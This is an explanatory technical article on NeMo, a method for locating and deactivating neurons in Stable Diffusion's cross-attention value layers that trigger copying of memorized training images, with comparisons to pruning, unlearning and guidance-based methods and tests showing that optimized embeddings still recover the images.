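# NeMo: finding and deactivating memorization neurons in diffusion models

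## How image generators come to copy their training images

NeMo is a method for stopping an image generator from copying particular pictures from its training data. It searches the model for the few internal units, or neurons, that trigger the copying of one training image, and sets their output to zero. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and tested it on Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model that turns a written caption into a picture. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes all five NeMo authors, found that the edited model mostly stops copying when given the original caption, but that other inputs still make it reproduce the image. Both findings depend on how such a model makes a picture and where the caption enters the process.

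### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it generates an image by removing predicted noise step by step, starting from random noise. Training runs in the opposite direction. The training program takes an image x₀, draws some random noise ε and a time step t between 1 and T, and mixes the two:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 on a fixed schedule, so x_t goes from almost the clean image at small t to almost pure noise at t = T. A neural network ε_θ takes x_t, the time step t and a numerical encoding y of the caption (the text embedding), and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to shrink the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖².

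To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one update until it reaches x₀:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t, y))

Here α_t is the schedule's factor for a single step, and ᾱ_t is the product of these factors up to step t. Faster samplers skip most of the steps, and Hintersdorf and colleagues used 50 steps. A random seed fixes the starting noise, and a different seed normally gives a visibly different picture for the same caption.

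Stable Diffusion adds two refinements. First, it works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a separately trained autoencoder produces and later turns back into pixels. Second, it uses classifier-free guidance: at every step it makes two noise predictions, ε_c with the caption and ε_∅ without it, and combines them as g·ε_c + (1 − g)·ε_∅. Setting g above 1 exaggerates the caption's effect on the prediction. Hintersdorf and colleagues set it to 7.

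The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net. Its "down-blocks" shrink the representation of the picture, a "mid-block" processes it at its smallest, and "up-blocks" enlarge it again. The caption has one way in, through the cross-attention layers inside these blocks. Each such layer applies three learned matrices, W_Q to the U-Net's current representation z_t of the picture, and W_K and W_V to the text embedding:

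Q = z_t W_Q,  K = yW_K,  V = yW_V

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q has one row for each position in the picture, while K and V have one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the caption. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each position matches each token. These scores are scaled using d, and the softmax then turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position gets an average of the rows of V, using these weights. Roughly, K determines where in the picture a word has an effect, and V determines what that effect is.

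In NeMo, a "neuron" is one output dimension of the value layer, W_V, and corresponds to one column of V. Deactivating a neuron sets its column to zero for every token. Any weighted average of zeros is zero, so that component of the caption's content reaches no part of the picture.

### Why some pictures come back

A model of this kind cannot store most of its training data. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright suit against the company behind Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London quoted evidence that the weights of versions 1.1 to 1.4 take up 3.44 gigabytes, while LAION-5B, a dataset of captioned web images used in their training, takes up about 220 terabytes. A single image also has little effect on the weights, because it shares each update with the other images in a small batch and is normally used again only after all the rest have been used.

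According to a technical primer that both parties to the suit agreed on, the presumed main cause of memorization is repetition, either because the same image appears many times in the data or because training makes too many passes over it. The image must also, according to the primer, contain patterns that the network cannot easily represent together with the rest of the data. The network then uses some of its weights to represent that one image, while the others still represent general patterns.

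Why this should produce the same picture from any starting noise is less obvious. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, derived an answer. Any noise prediction implies a guess at the finished image, since one can solve the mixing formula for x₀. Suppose the expected training error on one caption and its image x\*, at the noisiest step T, is at most ℓ. Then, from a noised version of x\*, the guess that the network makes with the caption lies within a distance r of x\* with probability at least

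1 − ((1 − ᾱ_T)/ᾱ_T) · (ℓ/r²)

As ᾱ_T approaches zero, the same holds when the model starts from pure noise. The input then contains almost no information about the picture, so the network must get that information from the caption and its weights. But when ᾱ_T is close to zero, the factor in front of ℓ is large, so only a very small error gives any guarantee.

Guidance then pushes further in the same direction. Without a caption, the first guess is close to μ, the average of all training latents. The combined guess is therefore near μ + g(x\* − μ), which overshoots the memorized image x\* because it is g times as far from μ. The result becomes the input to the next step, so even the prediction made without the caption can start to lean towards x\*. If both predictions are close enough to x\* at the last step, the output is a copy. Kim and colleagues assume a network that makes the best possible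 prediction from its input, which a real one only approximates, so their account explains how copying can arise but doesn't predict which images a given model will copy. It fits a pattern that NeMo uses in its SSIM memorization score. For memorized captions, subtracting the starting noise from the first noise prediction leaves much the same result from seed to seed.

### Two kinds of copying, and 500 captions

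Hintersdorf and colleagues cite two 2023 papers as evidence that diffusion models copy training images, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* by Carlini and colleagues and *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* by Somepalli and colleagues. There is no longer much dispute that this happens. In the London case, the technical experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training examples.

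Also in 2023, Ryan Webster published a tool for extracting such images and distinguished two kinds of memorization. In verbatim memorization, the model reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. In template memorization, it reproduces the composition or some parts of a training image while other details vary. In the NeMo experiments, several captions for podcast covers trigger verbatim memorization, and several for iPhone cases trigger template memorization.

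Those experiments, and nearly all the later ones, use Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 500 LAION captions whose images it memorized. Webster's tool found the captions, and Wen and colleagues collected them for a 2024 paper on detecting memorization. To sort them, Hintersdorf and colleagues generated ten images per caption and compared each with the original using SSCD, a network built for copy detection. SSCD converts each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine between their vectors. If the highest of the ten similarities was above 0.7, they classed the caption as verbatim, and otherwise as template. The original images for 16 captions were no longer available, so the team sorted those captions by eye.

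Kowalczuk and colleagues count 112 verbatim cases, which leaves 388 template cases. The template group contains every case that didn't qualify as verbatim, so it is probably varied. It makes up more than three quarters of the list, although the main results in both papers mostly concern the 112 verbatim cases.

The same tests are hard to run on newer models because few memorized captions are known for them. Developers trained later models on more carefully curated data and removed many duplicates, the presumed main cause of memorization. Hintersdorf and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion v2 and another model, DeepFloyd, and could not identify any properly memorized captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues later filtered a subset of Webster's captions and found clearly memorized images in Stable Diffusion v2.0. But Kowalczuk's group knows of no public list for any other model as comprehensive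 as the one for v1.4, so most of the evidence about NeMo comes from that model.

### Measuring whether the copying has stopped

An intervention against copying has to do two things: get rid of the copy and leave the model otherwise as good as it was. The two papers use these measures:

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD against the training image | A generated image and the original | Above 0.7 counts as a copy |
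| SSCD with and without the intervention | Images for the same caption before and after the change to the model | Low means that the picture changed |
| Diversity | Images for the same caption from different seeds, again by SSCD | Low means more variety |
| Memorization rate | The share of memorized images that the model copies in at least one of ten generations | 0 means no copies, 1 means that it can still copy every image |
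| CLIP alignment | An image and its caption, using CLIP, a network that places images and text in a common space | Higher means a better match |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Feature statistics of a large set of generated images and of real ones | Lower means more realistic images |

Hintersdorf and colleagues compute FID on captions from COCO, a standard collection of described photographs, so it measures damage to ordinary use but doesn't cover the memorized images. For the copying measures, they report medians over ten seeds. These seeds differ from the ones used to find the neurons, so that an effect limited to certain seeds isn't mistaken for success. The median can indicate little copying even when one seed in ten still produces the copy. Under the memorization rate, which Kowalczuk and colleagues use, such an image still counts as memorized.

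Template captions are a problem for all the SSCD measures. Before any intervention, the median similarity to the training image is 0.83 for verbatim captions and 0.04 for template captions. The template score was almost bound to be low because of how the team sorted the captions, and it has almost no room to fall further. For these captions, Hintersdorf and colleagues therefore rely on comparing the images generated with and without the intervention. This is a weaker test, because a low similarity score shows that the picture changed but not that the copied part did.

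### Why NeMo edits the model itself

In 2024, developers could already reduce copying by removing duplicates before training or rejecting samples that showed signs of memorization during it, but applying either method to a finished model meant retraining it, which is very expensive. They could also alter the caption or its embedding, or rescale the attention, while the model generated an image. This works well enough when a company runs the model on its own servers and gives customers only remote access.

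Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights and run the model on their own machine. They can then leave out any safeguard that acts during generation, because it is extra code around the model. NeMo was an attempt to build the protection into the weights before release, without retraining the model or slowing down generation. The method starts from a memorized caption, so the provider has to know which captions trigger copies. It also assumes that a small, identifiable part of the network is responsible for each copy.

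Whether an image remains in the weights may also matter legally. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics both through memorization in its language models and through the chatbot's output, according to AFP's *German court rules against OpenAI in copyright case* (2025). GEMA, the music rights society that brought the case, also won a suit against the music generator Suno in July 2026, as n-tv reported in *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). A week before the OpenAI decision, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights store none of Getty's pictures and are not an "infringing copy". But Getty had never argued that the weights contained copies, and the judge saw no evidence that the model had memorized any Getty work, so the ruling did not cover memorized images like the 112. In December 2025 the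 High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). If courts applied the Munich reasoning to pictures, a provider that only blocked the output would still be holding a copy in the model's weights.

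## How NeMo finds and deactivates the neurons

NeMo handles one memorized caption at a time. It first collects neurons that respond unusually strongly to the caption, adding more until deactivating them all together disrupts the copying of the training image. It then switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, wherever this doesn't bring the copying back. After each change it computes the SSIM memorization score, which needs only the first denoising step, so the search never has to generate a finished image.

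### Where NeMo searches

Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers: six in the down-blocks, one in the mid-block and nine in the up-blocks. NeMo searches the value layers of the first seven, numbered 1 to 7.

Hintersdorf and colleagues had a mathematical reason to prefer value layers. Query layers process the picture, so the caption affects them only indirectly. Key layers process the caption, but their output goes through a softmax, where the effect of one neuron depends on all the others in the layer. Setting one key neuron to zero may change the attention weights very little. Value neurons don't depend on each other in this way.

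They also tested the layers directly by setting the entire output of one key or value layer at a time to zero, generating ten images for each of 100 memorized captions, and comparing these with the training image for that caption. Value layers 1 and 7 had the largest effect on copying, and those in the up-blocks had almost none. Layers 2 to 6 had little effect on their own, but the team kept them in the search because silencing neurons in several layers at once might have a combined effect.

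Silencing key layers 4 and 6 also lowered the similarity to the training image, but the new pictures often no longer matched the caption or were of poor quality. A ruined picture has low similarity to the training image whether or not the model has memorized anything.

The team tested the convolutional layers, which process the picture without using the caption directly, by silencing a random half of the neurons in one down-block layer at a time. The model still reproduced the training images, though at lower quality, and in some cases generation collapsed altogether. Silencing neurons in the fully connected layers didn't stop the copying either. At least for the fully connected layers, this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kowalczuk and colleagues found that Wanda pruning, a rival method that removes carefully chosen weights from such layers, does stop copying from the original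 captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues say only that the value neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

A later experiment mostly supports this choice. Each cross-attention layer divides its neurons into groups called heads, and each head has its own attention weights. In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) picked the three heads per layer whose attention differed most with and without the caption, and removed the caption-specific part of their output. Doing this in the first four layers reduced the SSCD score against the training image from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing it in any of the other three groups of four layers reduced the score only to between 0.40 and 0.44. The early layers matter most, but the last four still had some effect (0.40), so NeMo may be less effective because it leaves out the up-blocks.

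Lian and colleagues also checked how many of NeMo's neurons belong to the heads they had selected, and found 61% overall and 77% in the first four layers. With eight heads per layer, three heads chosen at random would cover about 38%, so the two methods agree well beyond chance, though far from completely.

### Scoring memorization in one denoising step

To decide whether a change has worked, NeMo draws starting noise x_T from ten different seeds and runs the network once on each. It then subtracts the starting noise from the prediction:

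δ = ε_θ(x_T, T, y) − x_T

and rescales the result so that its values run from 0 to 1. For a memorized caption, one can already make out the rough structure of the final picture in these noise differences. For an ordinary caption they have no clear structure and vary widely from seed to seed.

NeMo compares two noise differences, δ⁽ⁱ⁾ and δ⁽ʲ⁾, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are:

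SSIM = [(2μ_i μ_j + C₁)(2σ_ij + C₂)] / [(μ_i² + μ_j² + C₁)(σ_i² + σ_j² + C₂)]

Here μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of the pixels in δ⁽ⁱ⁾, σ_ij is the covariance between δ⁽ⁱ⁾ and δ⁽ʲ⁾, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by values close to zero. Two identical noise differences score 1. The covariance makes the score depend on whether light and dark areas fall in the same places.

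To set a threshold, Hintersdorf and colleagues took 50,000 LAION captions that the model had not memorized. For each caption, they compared ten seeds pairwise and kept the highest score. These scores had a mean of 0.358 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The team set the threshold one standard deviation above the mean, at 0.428, which isn't very strict. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six ordinary captions exceeds it.

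The SSIM score also detects memorized captions. Its AUROC is 98%, meaning a randomly chosen memorized caption scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one 98% of the time. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary captions, it catches 87.6% of all memorized captions and 98.2% of the verbatim ones. Lian and colleagues tested four other detectors on the same model. Those detectors had AUROCs between 94.3% and 99.0% and caught between 34% and 83% of memorized captions at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lian and colleagues took their ordinary captions from other sources and generated only one image per caption, while the SSIM score uses ten seeds.

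Some seeds can mislead the search because a memorized caption doesn't always produce a copy. NeMo therefore discards a seed if its noise difference doesn't resemble that of any other seed. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) labelled 1,500 images from 300 memorized captions by hand and found that many captions gave quite varied results, including some pictures that weren't copies.

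The NeMo paper's main text and appendix differ on what NeMo compares after silencing neurons. According to the main text, it compares the silenced model's noise differences across seeds, and counts the caption as no longer memorized when the highest score is below 0.428. The appendix's pseudocode for both stages of the search instead compares the silenced model's noise differences with the intact model's.

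These tests can give different results. If silencing some neurons made the model produce the same new picture from every seed, the score between seeds would stay high, while the score between the intact and the silenced model would fall. The pseudocode also keeps the threshold of 0.428, although that number comes from comparisons between seeds. In practice the silenced model did produce varied pictures, so the choice of test probably doesn't affect the published results much, but anyone who rebuilds NeMo from the paper has to pick one version.

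### Collecting candidates

The first stage looks for neurons that behave unusually on the memorized caption. For each neuron, NeMo takes the absolute value of its output for every token in the caption and averages these values to get the activation a. It already has the neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary captions, and computes

z = (a − μ)/σ

A z of 5 means the activation is five standard deviations above its mean. The value layer's only input is the caption's embedding, so a is the same for every seed and denoising step, and NeMo needs to calculate it only once per caption.

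The search then proceeds in rounds:

1. Select every neuron whose z is above a cutoff, which starts at 5.
2. In each layer, also select the k neurons with the highest activations, where k starts at 0.
3. Silence all the selected neurons and compute the memorization score.
4. If the score is still above 0.428, lower the cutoff by 0.25, raise k by one and start another round.

The second step is meant to catch neurons that vary a lot even on ordinary captions. Their σ is large, so their z stays small even when they respond very strongly to the memorized caption. But the step also selects many neurons unrelated to the copying. By the ninth round, when the cutoff is 3, k is 8, so the step selects 56 neurons across the seven layers, whatever their z.

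The rounds normally end when the score falls below the threshold. NeMo also stops if the cutoff drops below a preset minimum first, and the second stage then uses the score reached so far as its threshold. NeMo can therefore return a list of neurons even when silencing them doesn't stop the copying. Hintersdorf and colleagues report this for a few captions, mostly template ones, with more than 100 neurons each.

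The pseudocode also differs from the main text by applying the cutoff to z itself, not its absolute value. Using the absolute value would also select unusually quiet neurons. The discrepancy probably matters little, since silencing a neuron that is already quiet has little effect.

### Removing the unnecessary ones

The second stage, refinement, starts with all the candidates silenced. NeMo switches the candidates in layer 1 back on, leaves those in the other layers off, and computes the score. If the score is still below the threshold, the layer 1 candidates weren't needed, and NeMo removes them from the candidates. Otherwise, NeMo silences them again. It does the same for each of the other layers, then tests the remaining neurons one at a time in the same way.

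The neurons that remain are the final set of memorization neurons. A provider can deactivate them permanently by setting the corresponding columns of the weight matrix W_V to zero before releasing the model.

Refinement keeps a neuron only if silencing the other remaining candidates isn't enough to stop the copying. This may explain why Kowalczuk and colleagues found that NeMo selected no neurons in value layer 7 for verbatim captions, even though silencing all of that layer had a large effect on copying in the layer tests. If silencing the candidates in earlier layers is enough, refinement drops those in layer 7, even if they also help to produce the copy.

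### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has two value layers with three neurons each, and a memorized caption produces these activations:

| Neuron | Layer | Mean μ | Deviation σ | Activation a | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 5.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.492 | 4.8 |
| C | 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| D | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.204 | 5.2 |
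| E | 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| F | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.4 |

In the first round, the cutoff is 5 and k is 0, so NeMo selects A and D. With both silenced, the score is 0.71, above 0.428. In the second round, the cutoff is 4.75 and k is 1. B passes the cutoff, and the top-k rule adds C and E, which have the highest activations in their layers. With all five silenced, the score falls to 0.31 and the first stage ends.

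NeMo begins refinement by switching A, B and C back on, with D and E still off. The score rises to 0.88, so NeMo switches all three off again. Next it switches D and E back on, with A, B and C off. The score is 0.34, still below the threshold, so NeMo drops D and E from its list of candidates.

It then tests the three remaining neurons one by one:

- With A on, and B and C off, the score is 0.39, so NeMo drops A.
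- With B on and only C off, the score is 0.66, so B has to stay silenced.
- With C on and only B off, the score is 0.79, so C has to stay silenced too.

The final set is B and C. NeMo dropped neuron A even though it had the highest z-score, and kept C, which turned out to be necessary despite its unremarkable z-score. NeMo uses the z-score only to pick candidates, then uses the memorization score to choose which of them to keep.

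The result can also depend on the order of the tests. Suppose silencing A and C would have given a score of 0.41. If NeMo had tested B before A, it would have dropped B and ended with A and C. Silencing the final neurons is enough to bring the score down, but other sets may also work, and some may be smaller.

### What each part contributes

Hintersdorf and colleagues reran NeMo with parts removed or settings changed. For verbatim captions, the table shows the median SSCD similarity between the generated images and the training image, which is 0.83 without any intervention. For template captions, it shows the median similarity between images generated with and without the intervention, which is 1 if nothing changes.

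| Setting | Neurons, verbatim | Neurons, template | Similarity to training image, verbatim | Similarity to unedited output, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (threshold 0.428) | 4 | 21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| No refinement | 26.5 | 674.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| No top-k rule | 11 | 30 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Threshold 0.288 | 10.5 | 32 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Threshold 0.358 | 6 | 30 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Threshold 0.498 | 3 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
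| Search with classifier-free guidance | 3 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Refinement makes the list of neurons much shorter and hardly affects how well the method works. For template captions, the first stage selects more than 30 times as many neurons as the final set contains.

Leaving out the top-k rule gives NeMo fewer candidates in each round, yet it selects more neurons in the end. This is probably because, without the neurons that respond strongly but vary a lot, the cutoff has to fall further before the score drops, which adds many neurons that each have a small effect. The result is also worse for template captions, since the images stay much closer to those of the unedited model.

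The threshold affects the number of neurons found far more than the amount of copying. For template captions, the median ranges from 7 to 32 neurons, while similarity stays low at every threshold. Guidance has a comparable effect. NeMo normally searches without it, because guidance needs a second noise prediction for every seed. Searching with guidance at strength 7 reduces the template median from 21 to 6 and leaves the images slightly closer to the originals. The figure of 21 neurons therefore depends heavily on the search settings and is not a fixed property of how the model stores a picture.

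The team also tried weakening the neurons instead of silencing them, by multiplying their activations by a fixed factor:

| Factor | Similarity to training image, verbatim |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 (default) | 0.09 |
| −0.25 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 to −1 | 0.08 |

Even at half strength, these neurons are usually enough for the model to produce an image close to the original. Most of the improvement comes from reducing their activations from 0.5 to 0.25 of their normal value. Reversing the sign of the activations brings almost no further benefit, so setting them to zero is enough.

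### Ordinary captions and running time

To test whether NeMo selects neurons only for memorized captions, Hintersdorf and colleagues ran it on 500 LAION captions that the model had not memorized and that they had not used to set the threshold. It found no neurons for 442 of them. For the other 58, it found a median of 62 neurons, far more than for a typical verbatim caption.

These 58 captions make up about 12% of the sample, which is unsurprising because the threshold is only one standard deviation above the mean. Finding neurons for a caption is not in itself evidence that the model has memorized its image, so a provider who ran NeMo on captions without first checking for memorization would deactivate many neurons for no reason.

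The search is quick because it needs no gradients and only one denoising step per seed. It takes an average of 15.7 seconds for a verbatim caption and 45.9 seconds for a template caption on machines with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Refinement takes more than 80% of this time because it reruns the network for every layer and every remaining candidate. At these speeds, searching all 500 memorized captions would take about five and a half hours.

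Lian and colleagues criticize NeMo for the extra computation needed to test several seeds for each caption. Their method needs no such search, and generated 500 images in under 19 minutes on one A100. But it has to run again for every image, whereas NeMo searches only once per caption.

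## How well NeMo prevents copying, compared with other methods

When the model receives the original captions, NeMo suppresses copying about as well as methods that intervene in every generation. It does much worse when a tester searches for other inputs that reproduce the training images.

### The 2024 comparison

Hintersdorf and colleagues compared NeMo with three existing methods, none of which changes the model's weights. Memorized captions have an unusually large effect on the noise prediction, so Wen and colleagues' method uses gradient descent to adjust the caption's embedding until the effect is weaker. Jie Ren and colleagues found that memorized captions concentrate attention on a few tokens, especially the marker at the end of the caption and the padding after it. The method they proposed in 2024 rescales the attention, blocking it to those tokens and shifting it towards the marker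 at the start. Somepalli and colleagues' method, the simplest of the three, adds random tokens to the caption.

As a control, Hintersdorf's team deactivated random neurons from the same layers instead of the ones NeMo found. The table gives medians. "Similarity between seeds" measures diversity, and lower values mean more variety.

| Method | Similarity to training image, verbatim | Similarity between seeds, verbatim | CLIP alignment, verbatim | Similarity to unedited output, template |
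|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Random neurons silenced | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| NeMo | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Embedding adjustment | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Attention rescaling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 random token | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 4 random tokens | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 10 random tokens | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

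Silencing random neurons did almost nothing, so NeMo's effect comes from its choice of neurons. But NeMo isn't clearly better than the other methods at preventing copying. Embedding adjustment got a lower similarity score, and adding four random tokens did as well as NeMo on verbatim captions. NeMo is more practical than embedding adjustment, which takes time and memory because it needs gradients for every caption and seed.

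For template captions, similarity to the training image stayed near zero. SSCD compares whole pictures, so it can miss a copied phone case or background when the rest of the picture differs. Kowalczuk and colleagues later used a measure from Di and colleagues that scores the foreground and background separately. The foreground counted as a copy for 14% of template images in the unedited model and 0% after NeMo. This is better evidence than the 2024 scores that NeMo works on these captions.

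To check for damage to ordinary pictures, Hintersdorf's team silenced increasingly large groups of the neurons NeMo had found, starting with those it selected most often. FID hardly changed with up to 750 neurons silenced, and silencing equal numbers of other neurons gave similar results. When measuring copying, however, the team silenced only the neurons NeMo had selected for the caption being tested. A provider releasing a protected model would have to silence the neurons for all known captions together.

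### Wanda pruning and the 2026 measurements

Wanda pruning also edits the weights, but in a different part of the network. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from a technique that shrinks language models by removing the weights that contribute least to their output. The adapted version instead removes the weights that contribute most when the model processes memorized captions.

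It works on the feed-forward networks, pairs of fully connected layers that follow the attention layers, and prunes the second layer of each pair. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖H_j‖₂

where H_j contains the values of input j across a set of memorized captions. For each output, the method takes the 1% of weights with the highest scores and keeps only those that score higher than they do with an empty caption. It repeats this for the first few denoising steps, then sets all the selected weights to zero.

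Chavhan and colleagues used Wanda to make ten pruned models, each from a different set of ten captions, and tested each model on the rest of the 500 captions. All ten copied less than the unedited model, and about as little as a model with embedding adjustment. Wanda can therefore protect images whose captions the provider doesn't know, whereas NeMo needs the caption of each image.

Kowalczuk and colleagues measured both methods again on the original verbatim captions, this time using all 500 captions to choose Wanda's weights. The memorization rate fell from 0.98 without intervention to 0.20 with NeMo and 0.00 with Wanda. With NeMo, the model therefore still copied about 22 of the 112 images at least once in ten generations, which the medians from 2024 did not show.

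The SSCD score after NeMo was also higher than in 2024, at 0.33 instead of 0.09. But the unedited model scored higher too, at 0.90 instead of 0.83 for verbatim captions and 0.17 instead of 0.04 for template captions. The two papers probably summarize the ten images per caption differently, so the memorization rate is safer to use.

Wanda's better result came with a larger loss of image quality, as measured by FID, than silencing NeMo's neurons for verbatim captions. FID rose from 14.44 for the unedited model to 15.16 with those neurons silenced and 16.86 with Wanda. Silencing NeMo's neurons for template captions raised it to 18.97, a larger change than expected from the 2024 test. KID, a related measure of image quality, improved slightly in the same test, so it is unclear how much worse the images were.

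### Testing whether the image is gone

If a caption no longer produces a copy of an image, the model may have lost the image, or it may still be able to produce it from another input. Kowalczuk's team tested this by searching for other inputs that would bring the image back.

Their removal test keeps the edited model's weights fixed and changes only the text embedding. Gradient descent starts from the embedding of the memorized caption and adjusts it so that the model gets better at predicting the noise in noised versions of the training image. This is the model's ordinary training objective. The noise and the time step vary throughout, so the optimized embedding has to work from any starting noise. The team then generates ten images with it and checks for copies.

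With optimized embeddings, the memorization rate returned to 0.99 for NeMo and about 0.72 for Wanda. The team repeated the test on Stable Diffusion v2.0 with 32 clearly memorized images. NeMo's default settings had not stopped the copying there, so the team first made its search more aggressive. With the original captions, the rates were 0.06 for NeMo and 0.00 for Wanda. With optimized embeddings, they rose to 1.00 and 0.53.

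One problem is that such a search could force a model to produce any picture, memorized or not. An embedding consists of 59,136 numbers and the latent of an image only 16,384, so the search has plenty of freedom. When Kowalczuk's team tried 100 ordinary COCO photographs, the unedited model reproduced all of them after 1,000 steps of optimization.

The search usually recovered memorized images within about ten steps, but needed about 500 for non-memorized ones. Even pictures the model had generated from a caption, and so was known to be able to produce, took up to 200 steps. The team therefore stops the test at 50 steps, when at most 2% of non-memorized images count as copies.

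The margin is narrower than the figure of 500 suggests, because the search could reproduce 8% of non-memorized images after 100 steps and 25% after 150. For NeMo, the exact step limit hardly matters, since a single step was enough to reproduce 73% of the memorized images. It matters more for Wanda, whose rate rose from 18% after 10 steps to 49% after 25.

Two other checks support the test. Starting from random embeddings gave nearly the same rates, 0.99 for NeMo and 0.78 for Wanda, so the result doesn't depend on starting near the memorized caption. The team also limited the size of the embeddings to the smallest they could obtain from real text. With this limit, memorized images still came back within 50 steps, while non-memorized ones took 10,000. The test shows that memorized images remain far easier to reproduce than others after NeMo, though it can't prove that an image is absent from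 a model.

More aggressive pruning either failed to prevent copying or degraded image quality too much. After five runs of NeMo, each on newly found embeddings, further searches still recovered 99% of the images. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, lowered the recovery rate to 1% but raised FID to 37.34.

How much this matters depends on what the user has access to. The search needs the model's weights and a copy of the training image, so it can only check for images the user already has. Someone who can only type captions has a harder task. Kowalczuk's team searched for text prompts that would restore the images, using UnlearnDiffAtk, a method for recovering concepts that developers have tried to erase. It recovered no images after either NeMo or Wanda. This doesn't prove that no such prompt exists, and some of the original captions still work after NeMo. Even so, Kowalczuk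 and colleagues accept that pruning is a "useful first layer of protection" against ordinary captions. They apply a stricter standard because anyone can inspect a published model, and because a person may have a legal right to have their data deleted.

### Retraining the model to forget

Kowalczuk's own method did best in the removal test. It fine-tunes the whole model on optimized embeddings. For each memorized image, it searches for an embedding that makes the model reproduce the image, then trains the model to produce a substitute picture from that embedding. It repeats the search in each pass through the images because training changes the model. It also trains on ordinary captioned images to preserve quality.

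The substitute images come from NeMo. When the neurons it identifies are deactivated, the model responds to a memorized caption with images that have similar content but aren't copies. These substitutes are essential because after five passes of training on ordinary images alone, optimized embeddings still recovered 98% of the memorized images. Five passes with the substitutes reduced that rate to 2%, and the same procedure reduced it to 6% on Stable Diffusion v2.0.

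The procedure takes about two and a half hours for 112 images on one A100 chip. FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61, but other measures of quality were less favourable. The team also used PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer, to rank the output of five versions of Stable Diffusion. The fine-tuned model had an average rank of 3.19, where lower is better, compared with 2.61 for the unedited model, 2.97 for NeMo and 3.49 for Wanda. A further round of training on ordinary images improved the fine-tuned model's rank to 2.74 and left its memorization rate at 0.03.

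The test favours this method because the method trains on the same kind of embedding that the test searches for. A harder version, with 100 steps from random starting points, still recovered 29% of the memorized images. Some trace of them probably remained, because 100 steps recovered only 8% of non-memorized images from the unedited model. When training also used 100-step searches, the harder test recovered only 5% of the memorized images.

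Three other methods that retrain the model did worse. SISS trains a model to forget one chosen image while keeping its other abilities, but the removal test still recovered 39% of the images. This was partly because SISS needs both copies and non-copies generated from variants of the same caption, and the team couldn't obtain them for 9 of the 112 images, so those images stayed in the model. The team started again from the original model for each image, so the result doesn't show how well SISS would remove many images at once.

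ESD and Concept Ablation are designed to erase broad concepts, such as nudity or an artistic style, rather than individual images. On the original captions, ESD reduced the memorization rate to 0.11 and Concept Ablation reduced it to 0.29, but with optimized embeddings the rates returned to 0.98 and 0.97. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect that both methods fail because they train against only a single caption or variants of it, so other inputs can still produce the image.

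### Newer methods that act during generation

Other researchers have continued to work on methods that leave the weights alone. GUARD, which Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, changes the guidance formula. At each step the model makes three noise predictions: ε_∅ without the caption, ε⁻ with the caption as usual, and ε⁺ with the caption but reduced attention to certain tokens. GUARD combines them as

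ε̂ = ε_∅ + s(ε⁺ − ε_∅) − r(ε⁻ − ε_∅)

The first bracket steers the picture towards the version with reduced attention, and the second steers it away from what the caption would normally produce. The numbers s and r set the strength of each. GUARD chooses tokens that receive unusually high attention, using a z-score much as NeMo does for neurons.

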